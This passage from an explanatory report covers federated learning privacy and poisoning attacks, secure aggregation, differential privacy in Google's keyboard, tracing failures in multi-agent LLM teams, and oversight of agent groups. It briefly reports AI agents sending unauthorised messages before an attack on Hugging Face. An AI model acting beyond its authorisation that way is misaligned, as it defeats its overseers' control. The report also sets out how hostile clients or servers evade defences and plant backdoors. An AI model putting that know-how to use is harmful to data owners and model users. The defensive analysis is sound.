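Recovery also fell as the total grew, to a little over 40% at 512 sentences, and approached zero in the largest tests, which went up to 65,536 tokens. A round with 6,500 phones would exceed that total even if each phone trained on only 16 tokens. The attack also works best on one family of model designs, which includes Pythia and GPT-J.

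### How serious is the threat?

Du and colleagues concluded that gradient inversion is fragile and easy to defend against in practice. They found that it works only early in training, that it becomes much harder when clients take many local steps, and that simple processing of the update, such as rounding its numbers, can defeat it. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) had also concluded that earlier work probably exaggerated the risk. Both conclusions are based mainly on attacks that recover images.

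The newer results weaken part of this case. Li and Li still recovered substantial text after several local steps. When Kalikman and colleagues stored updates at half the usual precision, their score for batches of four passages fell only from 99.1 to 94.5, though coarser rounding might lower it further. The case remains strong for rounds with thousands of phones, but it is much weaker for a handful of hospitals that fine-tune a language model on patients' notes, because little averaging protects the notes from a server that sees each hospital's update separately.

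### Adding updates without seeing them

The server needs only the sum of the updates, and secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that gives it the sum without the parts. In the version by Bonawitz and colleagues, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one adds and the other subtracts. Three clients with private values x₁, x₂ and x₃ send:

- Client 1: x₁ + m₁₂ + m₁₃
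- Client 2: x₂ − m₁₂ + m₂₃
- Client 3: x₃ − m₁₃ − m₂₃

Every mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the total is x₁ + x₂ + x₃. For example, let the values be 5, 8 and 2 and the masks m₁₂ = 37, m₁₃ = 81 and m₂₃ = 64. Arithmetic wraps around at 100, as a clock does at 12. The clients send 23, 35 and 57, which add up to 115. This wraps around to 15, the correct sum. The server learns nothing from any single message, because the masks are random and every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely.

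A real update needs a mask for every parameter. To save traffic, each pair of clients agrees on one short secret and uses the same program to expand it into a long list of masks. With 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

Phones often lose their connection partway through. If client 3 disappears, the first two messages add up to 58, which still includes m₁₃ and m₂₃. Each client therefore splits its secret into shares beforehand and gives them to the others, so that a large enough group can rebuild the secret but a smaller group learns nothing. Clients 1 and 2 send the server their shares of client 3's secret, and the server uses them to work out that the leftover masks add up to 45 after wrapping. Subtracting 45 from 58 gives 13, the sum of the two remaining clients' values.

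This repair creates a new danger because if client 3's message was only late, or the server lied about its absence, the server would have both the message and the masks and could compute x₃. Each client therefore adds a second mask of its own and distributes shares of that too. The other clients will help remove a client's pairwise masks if it dropped out, or its own mask if it did not, but never both. The protocol still works if up to a third of the clients drop out.

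Secure aggregation hides who contributed what, but the server still sees the sum. In the typed-words example, it still learns that somebody typed a certain word. If there are only two clients, either can subtract its own update from the sum and see the other's. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues needed only the average, so secure aggregation would not have stopped it. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) reports that a server limited to aggregated updates could still extract enough information about the clients' data to prepare a poisoned model.

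### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much the result can depend on any one client. Let M be a randomised training procedure, and let D and D′ be two groups of clients that differ by one member. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means the resulting model would have been almost as likely without that client. The number δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails.

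Training achieves this in two steps. First, each client clips its update Δ to a maximum length C, as in norm bounding, by replacing it with

Δ · min(1, C/‖Δ‖)

Second, the server adds random noise with standard deviation zC to every parameter of the sum. The noise multiplier z is the ratio of this standard deviation to C, the most that one client could have contributed.

Clipping alone did nothing against Shrikanth and colleagues' attack, which still recovered 100 of 128 sentences, because shrinking an update leaves its pattern intact. Adding noise reduced exact recovery to zero at every level they tried. Partial recovery is harder to prevent. The table gives Kalikman and colleagues' scores for how much the recovered text overlapped with the original tokens after they added noise directly to one client's update.

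| Passages in the batch | No noise | Noise of 0.0001 | Noise of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

In a separate test, the accuracy of a fine-tuned Gemma model barely changed until the noise exceeded 0.01, so a client could add more noise than the table covers with little loss of accuracy. But these tests included neither clipping nor a calculation of ε, so the noise levels provide no formal privacy guarantee.

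A strong privacy guarantee can reduce accuracy. *SafeLM* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) reports 98.2% accuracy without differential privacy and 93.8% with ε = 1. The task was based on records of network traffic, so the size of the drop may be different for text.

### Google's keyboard

The best-documented deployment is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the settings for British English as a clipping limit of C = 5, a noise multiplier of z = 7 and at least 6,500 phones per round. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 35, which becomes about 0.005 after the server divides by 6,500. One phone can change any parameter of the average by at most 5/6,500, or about 0.0008, which is one-seventh of the noise's standard deviation.

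More phones per round allow more privacy for the same accuracy. A run with 500 phones and z = 0.54 was about as accurate as one with 6,500 phones and z = 7. The average had nearly the same amount of noise in both runs, but each phone's contribution to it was 13 times smaller in the larger run.

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, report more than 30 Gboard models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69, all with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The Brazilian Portuguese model, which had the lowest ε, was trained for 2,000 rounds over 14 days, with more than 12,000 phones in each round and no phone taking part more than twice. In tests with users, the private models did about as well as the models they replaced, or better.

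The table translates some of these guarantees into probabilities. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular phone took part in training. The last column shows how certain the observer could become, at most, by studying the model, ignoring δ.

| Model | ε | e^ε | Highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Brazil | 0.994 | 2.7 | 73% |
| Spanish, Spain, 2024 | 3.42 | 31 | 97% |
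| Spanish, Spain, 2022 | 8.9 | 7,300 | 99.99% |
| Weakest guarantee reported | 13.69 | 880,000 | 99.9999% |

Xu and Zhang describe ε = 10 as reasonable and ε = 1 as strong. By this measure, a guarantee near 10 rules out very little. But the guarantee is a worst-case limit, and they cite research suggesting that real models may be more private than guaranteed.

Small language communities get weaker privacy protection. If a community has a million phones and each training round uses 6,500, a phone must take part again after about 153 rounds on average, and each time it does, the model can reveal more about its data. Xu and colleagues conclude that strong privacy guarantees are difficult to achieve for a population of that size if training takes 3,000 rounds.

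In these deployments the server adds the noise, so the guarantee protects users from people who study the finished model, but not from the server. Secure aggregation would partly protect users from the server, but Xu and Zhang list only two models that used it, the ones for Spanish in Spain and English in the United States.

### Why privacy gets in the way of inspection

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean compare individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to hide. In the earlier example, five clients proposed changes of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 50. A server that receives all five values can discard the 50. With secure aggregation, it receives only the total of 54, which would be the same if five honest clients had each proposed 10.8.

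Using the total differently cannot solve this. *GuardFed* (2025) cites a proof by Blanchard and colleagues that no linear combination of updates, such as a sum or a weighted average, can tolerate even one Byzantine client. Bonawitz and colleagues assumed that all clients follow the protocol. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that when some do not, the encryption lets an attacker submit any parameters. The encryption also hides evidence that might show which client was responsible.

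When Gboard uses secure aggregation, each phone clips its own update because the server cannot see individual updates. A hostile client that controls its software can skip this step, so clipping alone does not protect against such clients.

### Partial answers

**Proofs of size.** A client can attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden update is no longer than a set limit. With a limit of 1.5, the server would reject the update of 50 without learning any of the others. The attacker could still send 1.5, with the same effect as under norm bounding. The proof covers only length, so it misses backdoors and small, steady shifts that stay within the limit. Checking millions of hidden numbers also takes a lot of computation. ELSA is a protocol that verifies the aggregation despite malicious participants, but *When the Aggregator Cheats* describes it as still resource-intensive for models with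 billions of parameters.

**Small groups.** The server can run secure aggregation separately within groups of clients, then compare the groups' averages. *DSFL* (2025) proposes a version with two servers. Smaller groups help the server isolate attackers but blend each client's data with fewer others'. With 100 clients, a median over individual updates withstands 49 attackers. If each attacker is in a different group, a median over groups of five withstands 9, and a median over groups of 20 withstands only 2. But groups of five may be too small for privacy, since Shrikanth and colleagues recovered most of the sentences from an average over four clients.

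**Testing the merged model.** In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), clients measure the merged model's loss on their own data and report it to the server. The server uses these reports to adjust the reputation of every client that took part in the previous round, and favours clients with good reputations in the next. This works with secure aggregation because the server never needs to see an individual client's update. But honest clients also lose reputation after a bad round, hostile clients can report false losses, and a backdoor that doesn't affect ordinary inputs will not raise the loss.

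**Trusted hardware.** A protected area of a processor can decrypt the updates, compare them and release only the merged model. The hardware also signs a statement of which program it is running, so clients can check the program before sending anything. This comes closest to removing the conflict, because any robust rule can run inside the protected area. But everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of its design. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes Google's use of secure hardware for server-side processing that outsiders can verify.

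**Clipping and noise.** Differential privacy also limits poisoning if the clipping is enforced. At ε = 0.994, one hostile client can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 2.7, ignoring δ. For ten clients working together, the limit is e^9.94, or about 21,000, so the guarantee soon stops being useful against groups. Mohammad and Bayazıt cite earlier work in which clipping partly prevented backdoors. Like robust aggregation, clipping and noise disadvantage unusual users, such as speakers of a rare dialect.

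### If the server cheats

Most of these protections assume a server that is curious but follows the protocol. A dishonest one has several ways around them.

Phones can't contact or identify one another directly, so the server passes along the public keys from which each pair derives its secret. The server could substitute its own keys and learn every mask. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it tolerable because the code for the key exchange is small enough for outsiders to audit, a third party or trusted hardware could run it, and an attacker who breaks into the server after the exchange gains nothing.

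The server can also invent clients. If 99 of the 100 participants in a round are fake, the server can subtract their updates from the sum, leaving the one real update. This is a Sybil attack by the server, and the 2016 analysis did not cover servers that collude with clients.

The server can also send out a model designed to leak clients' data. Du and colleagues describe attacks in which the server inserts an extra layer that separates the examples in a batch, or sets parameters so that only one example affects the update. They consider such attacks impractical because clients could easily notice the strange model. That is plausible for a hospital with its own engineers, but a phone's owner would depend on software to check the model, and the server's operator may have written that software.

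Finally, the server can leave out the noise. Clients can prevent this by each adding a little of their own. For a total standard deviation of 35, each of 6,500 phones would add noise with a standard deviation of 35/√6,500, or about 0.43. In 2024 Xu and Zhang were working on extending Gboard's method so that clients add noise. But if all the other participants are fakes that add no noise, only the one real phone's own noise, with its standard deviation of 0.43, hides an update of length up to 5.

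Even a server that learns nothing about its clients can alter the merged model before sending it out. *When the Aggregator Cheats* points out that standard secure aggregation does not prevent this. A client that receives a model with a backdoor cannot tell whether another client or the server planted it.

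## Who can answer for a joint decision

When a joint decision causes harm, the people affected may want to trace which members contributed to it, have someone explain it, get it corrected, and know who must answer for it. A group can provide some of these without the others. A bank whose agents wrongly reject a loan can reverse the decision and compensate the customer without finding out which agent made the mistake. A shared ledger can show which robot submitted which estimate without showing why the estimates were wrong.

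| | A swarm's choice between two sites | A federated model |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Engineers can reconstruct who influenced whom if each robot logs the messages it receives | The server can log each client's update, unless secure aggregation hides it |
| Explain | The rule is simple, but chance meetings between robots may have settled the outcome | Engineers have to infer the cause by testing the model |
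| Correct | The operator can redirect the robots until they act on the choice | The operator has to retrain or repair the model, then replace every copy |
| Answer | Whoever set the rules and deployed the swarm | Whoever ran the training and released the model |

Even a complete trace of a joint decision may explain very little. In the earlier example of 50 copying robots with a 60% quorum, a quarter of decisions favour the worse option. After such a failure, engineers could see from the logs which robot copied which, but every robot followed its rule. The useful explanation is that the quorum was too low, which engineers learn by studying many runs.

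### Does a collective leave nobody responsible?

If people are responsible only for what they decided or could have foreseen, then arguably nobody is responsible for a joint decision by AI systems. No member made the decision, and the designer wrote only the rule and could not foresee what the group would choose.

Both parts of this argument predate today's AI systems. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for them. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do, so it would be unjust to hold them responsible for its actions.

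Thompson held individual officials responsible according to what they contributed, what they knew and whether they had a choice. He rejected both blaming only the person at the top and blaming the whole group. In an AI collective, the same test points to the people who chose the aggregation rule, admitted the members and deployed the system.

These people can't predict a particular result, but they can often predict the group's failure rate. In the example, a higher quorum would have prevented most of the errors, but the swarm would have taken longer to decide. A designer who chooses the lower quorum accepts more errors in return for speed and can be asked to justify that. Similarly, in the earlier federated case, whoever weighted the two clients by their number of examples chose a model that served the smaller client badly.

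This reply is weaker when testing would not have revealed the failure. Ashery and colleagues' agents developed group preferences that they did not have individually, so an operator who had tested each agent alone might reasonably have been surprised. That excuse is harder to make now, because Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that individually safe agents may be unsafe together and recommend testing the whole group in stages. An operator who still can't predict what a group will do can limit its powers or not deploy it.

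Even if Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame, someone may still have to repair the damage. Under product liability law in many countries, for example, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product without having been careless.

The hardest cases involve several organisations. One may write the rule, another admit the members and a third deploy the system. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call the resulting problem "diffuse causation", in which harm emerges from many reasonable actions and no single one is decisive. They suggest assigning accountability beforehand to roles, such as the system's owner or the person who approves its actions. This is the most practical answer to the responsibility gap because it doesn't depend on finding a culprit afterwards.

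The person named as responsible also needs enough power to do the job. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that humans can remain formally responsible while the practical ability to understand and intervene is split among operators, companies and machines. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control.

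### How well can anyone trace a failure?

The best evidence on tracing comes from teams of language-model agents that take turns. Many of these teams have an orchestrator, so they are not strictly collectives. Tracing is probably harder in a swarm, where many members act at once.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 such systems. They looked for the "decisive error" in each, meaning the earliest action that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success, provided the later steps followed correctly. Three experts needed about 84 hours to label the failures, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

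The researchers then asked language models to find the errors. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for random guessing. The best method for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all the methods scored close to zero at finding the step.

Newer systems do much better on the same failures. The table compares results when the model did not have the correct answer to the task. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) used Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers.

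| Method | Automatically built teams: agent | Automatically built teams: step | Hand-built team: agent | Hand-built team: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Jev, whole log at once | 64.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 24.1% |
| BLADE, using Jev | 66.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 31.0% |

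BLADE examines the points where one agent uses another's work. In one failure, a program correctly found that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and later agents repeated the mistake. BLADE tries to distinguish the agent that introduced such an error from those that passed it on. It found the right step in nine more of the 184 failures than Jev did by reading the whole log, so most of the improvement since 2025 seems to come from the newer model. The failures have been public since 2025, so newer models may also have seen some of them in training.

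Guo and colleagues report a higher average across five sets of failures, 66.8% for identifying the agent and 57.6% for identifying the step. But three of those sets contain errors that researchers inserted into successful runs, and these errors may be easier to find. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that the collection those three sets come from contains cues that can help a model predict the answer. Guo and colleagues removed the cues they knew about, including one that revealed the inserted step in 636 of 811 runs.

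Better records help too. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) logged what each agent received as well as what it produced. On 220 failures, their method identified the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. When they removed the inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Testing the diagnosis by rerunning the system from a suspected step raised accuracy in identifying the step to 33%. The model had the correct answer to the task in these tests, which makes tracing easier.

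Experts also disagree about what counts as the cause of a failure. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent assigned to check facts misses it. The first agent caused the failure under Zhang and colleagues' definition, but the checker caused it under Chen and colleagues', because the group could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. Investigators with the same logs would therefore blame different agents depending on which definition they used.

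*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 289 logs in which experts disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first and treat writing code as the mistake, while another accepts either approach. The researchers argue that language models scored badly in earlier tests largely because those tests allowed only one right answer. The experts' disagreement also means that a log often isn't enough to establish which agent was at fault.

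These tools are more reliable for improving a system than for assigning blame in a single case. Zhang and colleagues' three methods all correctly identified which agent in the hand-built team failed most often, but were often wrong about individual failures.

### Scoring each client's contribution

In federated learning, every participating client influences the model, so engineers usually ask how much each one contributed. They often measure this with the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. A client's Shapley value is the effect of adding it to the group, averaged over every possible order in which the clients could join one at a time.

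Suppose three hospitals train a diagnostic model, and hospitals A and B have similar patients.

| Hospitals taking part | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50% |
| A alone, or B alone | 70% |
| C alone | 60% |
| A and B | 72% |
| A and C, or B and C | 80% |
| All three | 82% |

The full group loses only 2 points without A, because B can replace most of what A provides. It also loses 2 without B, and it loses 10 without C. Scoring hospitals by these losses would give A and B only 2 points each, though together they provide 22. The Shapley value averages the 20 points A adds when it joins before B and the 2 it adds when it joins after, which gives A 11. B also gets 11 and C gets 10. These scores add up to 32, the full gain over guessing.

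The method is vulnerable to Sybil attacks. If A registers a second time with the same data, its two identities get 7 points each, for a total of 14. B's score drops to 8, although neither hospital has contributed anything new.

Exact scores also require a model for every possible combination of clients, which means more than a million models for 20 clients. Engineers can estimate the scores by sampling some of the joining orders, or by combining stored updates instead of retraining. The second method requires each client's individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

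A Shapley value measures how useful a client's contribution is on a particular test, which is different from the client's responsibility for harm. If the test contains no speakers of a rare dialect, their phones may score close to zero. A client that plants a backdoor can keep a good score because the model still handles ordinary inputs correctly. Once investigators find the backdoor, they can instead score clients by how much each one increases the backdoor's success rate.

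### Removing one client's influence

Federated unlearning is meant to produce the model that training would have produced without a particular client. It can be used when a hospital withdraws from a project, a patient uses a legal right to have personal data erased, or an operator discovers that a client was hostile.

Subtracting the client's updates doesn't achieve this. Suppose three clients with equal weight train one parameter that starts at 0. Clients A and B have data that favour 0, and client C has data that favour 6. In each round, every client moves halfway from the shared value to the value its data favour, and the server averages the results.

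1. In the first round, A and B stay at 0 and C proposes 3, so the shared value becomes 1.
2. In the second round, A and B each propose 0.5 and C proposes 3.5, so the shared value becomes 1.5.

C's changes were 3 and 2.5, and a third of each went into the average, about 1.83 in total. Subtracting this from the final value leaves −0.33, but without C the value would have stayed at 0. The subtraction removes too much because A and B had already begun to correct C's influence in the second round.

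Retraining from scratch without C gives the right result, but it takes a lot of computation, and many phones from the original training may no longer be available. FedEraser, which Gaoyang Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, reduces the computation by reusing clients' old updates. The remaining clients do a small amount of new training to adjust those updates, and the server uses the adjusted updates to build an approximation of the retrained model. This requires the server to store individual updates, which can expose the clients' data.

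Outsiders can't easily verify that unlearning has worked, since a model may retain traces of the removed data that tests don't detect. Unlearning also doesn't change copies of the model that people have already downloaded. Min Chen and colleagues showed in 2021 that it can even create a new privacy risk, because someone who compares a model before and after unlearning may be able to tell whose data the operator removed. Strong differential privacy can reduce the need for unlearning because it limits each client's influence from the start.

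### What official guidance asks for

The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues is the more detailed of two by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, written with support from the Australian government. The 2025 report covers agents within one organisation and describes how to identify and analyse their risks, but it proposes no remedies. The 2026 report adds remedies and considers agents from different organisations. It does not commit the government to any policy, and organisations can choose among the measures it lists.

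Its advice depends on who governs the agents:

- Within one organisation, every running agent should have its own identity and a named owner. Logs should record each agent's actions, messages and relevant context, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure.
- When several organisations share a system, each signs the record of its own agents' actions. A shared identity system links the records, and a tamper-evident log prevents any member from changing them unnoticed.
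- In open networks, members may have no common rules and no way to identify one another. An organisation can limit what its agents are able to do there, or voluntarily adopt shared standards.

Reid and colleagues also recommend that agents exchange forms with fixed fields instead of free text. An agent booking a flight can stop and ask if the field for the departure airport is empty. A sentence that leaves out the airport is easier to misread, and a log of such sentences is harder to check.

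Unlike this guidance, the European Union's AI Act is legally binding. Its rules for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, place most duties on the provider. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Organisations that use the system must assign trained people to oversee it and must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

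The Act has no separate category for clients in federated learning. If a company trains a diagnostic model with three hospitals and sells it under its own name, the company is the provider. The hospitals' duties as participants would come mainly from their contracts with the company and from data protection law. A hospital that later substantially modifies the system can become a provider itself.

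Legal responsibility is less clear when hospitals train and release a model together. Data protection law has rules for "joint controllers", who decide together how to use personal data, but the AI Act has no equivalent for joint providers. The hospitals would therefore be wise to agree in writing which of them will take on the provider's duties.

Federated learning also makes it difficult for the provider to meet one of these duties, which is to ensure that the training data are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The Act's introductory text mentions training methods that leave data where they are as a way to protect privacy, but adds that the data quality duties still apply. A provider that can't see the data has to rely on checks that each client runs locally, and trust that the clients ran them.

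### What a supervisor can do in time

A human supervisor usually can't approve every step of a group's work. If 50 agents each take one action a minute, they take 3,000 actions an hour. A person who spends 30 seconds on each can review 120 of them, or 4%. Reid and colleagues also warn that people who face constant requests for approval begin to trust the system too much and approve without checking.

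The proposed remedies start with a limit on each reviewer's workload. When requests exceed the limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Software can handle minor actions that are easy to reverse, leaving people to examine the serious ones. The operator can also insert known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. Reviewers need the power to stop agents and undo their actions, and a command to stop an agent has to reach any other agents it has started.

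Access to the logs helps only if someone understands them. According to War on the Rocks, the agents' unauthorised messages were visible within OpenAI from May 2026, before the July attack on Hugging Face, but their broader significance became clear only after a security alert in July.

The supervisor of a robot swarm can intervene most easily between the decision and its execution. Honeybees have such an interval while they warm up for flight, and a designer could build a similar pause into a swarm. The pause works for choosing a building site but may take too long for containing a chemical spill.

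A supervisor who can't command every robot may still be able to steer the swarm by controlling a few that always advertise a different option. Suppose 50 robots that copy one another have settled on a site they rate at 1, and the supervisor learns that the site is about to flood. By the earlier formula for stubborn members, the supervisor needs to control at least 10 robots to move the swarm to a site rated 0.8. If the second site is rated 0.95, three are enough. In a swarm that uses cross-inhibition, the supervisor would need about nine robots for the site rated 0.8 and seven for the one rated 0.95. Moving the swarm quickly takes more robots than these minimums.

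Frequent intervention can also make a swarm perform worse. Phillip Walker and colleagues introduced the term "neglect benevolence" in 2012 for situations in which an operator gets better results by waiting for the swarm to settle before giving another command.

The supervisor of a federated model has more time before the decision takes effect. Google trained its Brazilian Portuguese keyboard model over 14 days, which left many opportunities to test it, stop the training or return to an earlier version. After release, the operator can replace a faulty model, but an offline phone keeps using the old one until it reconnects.
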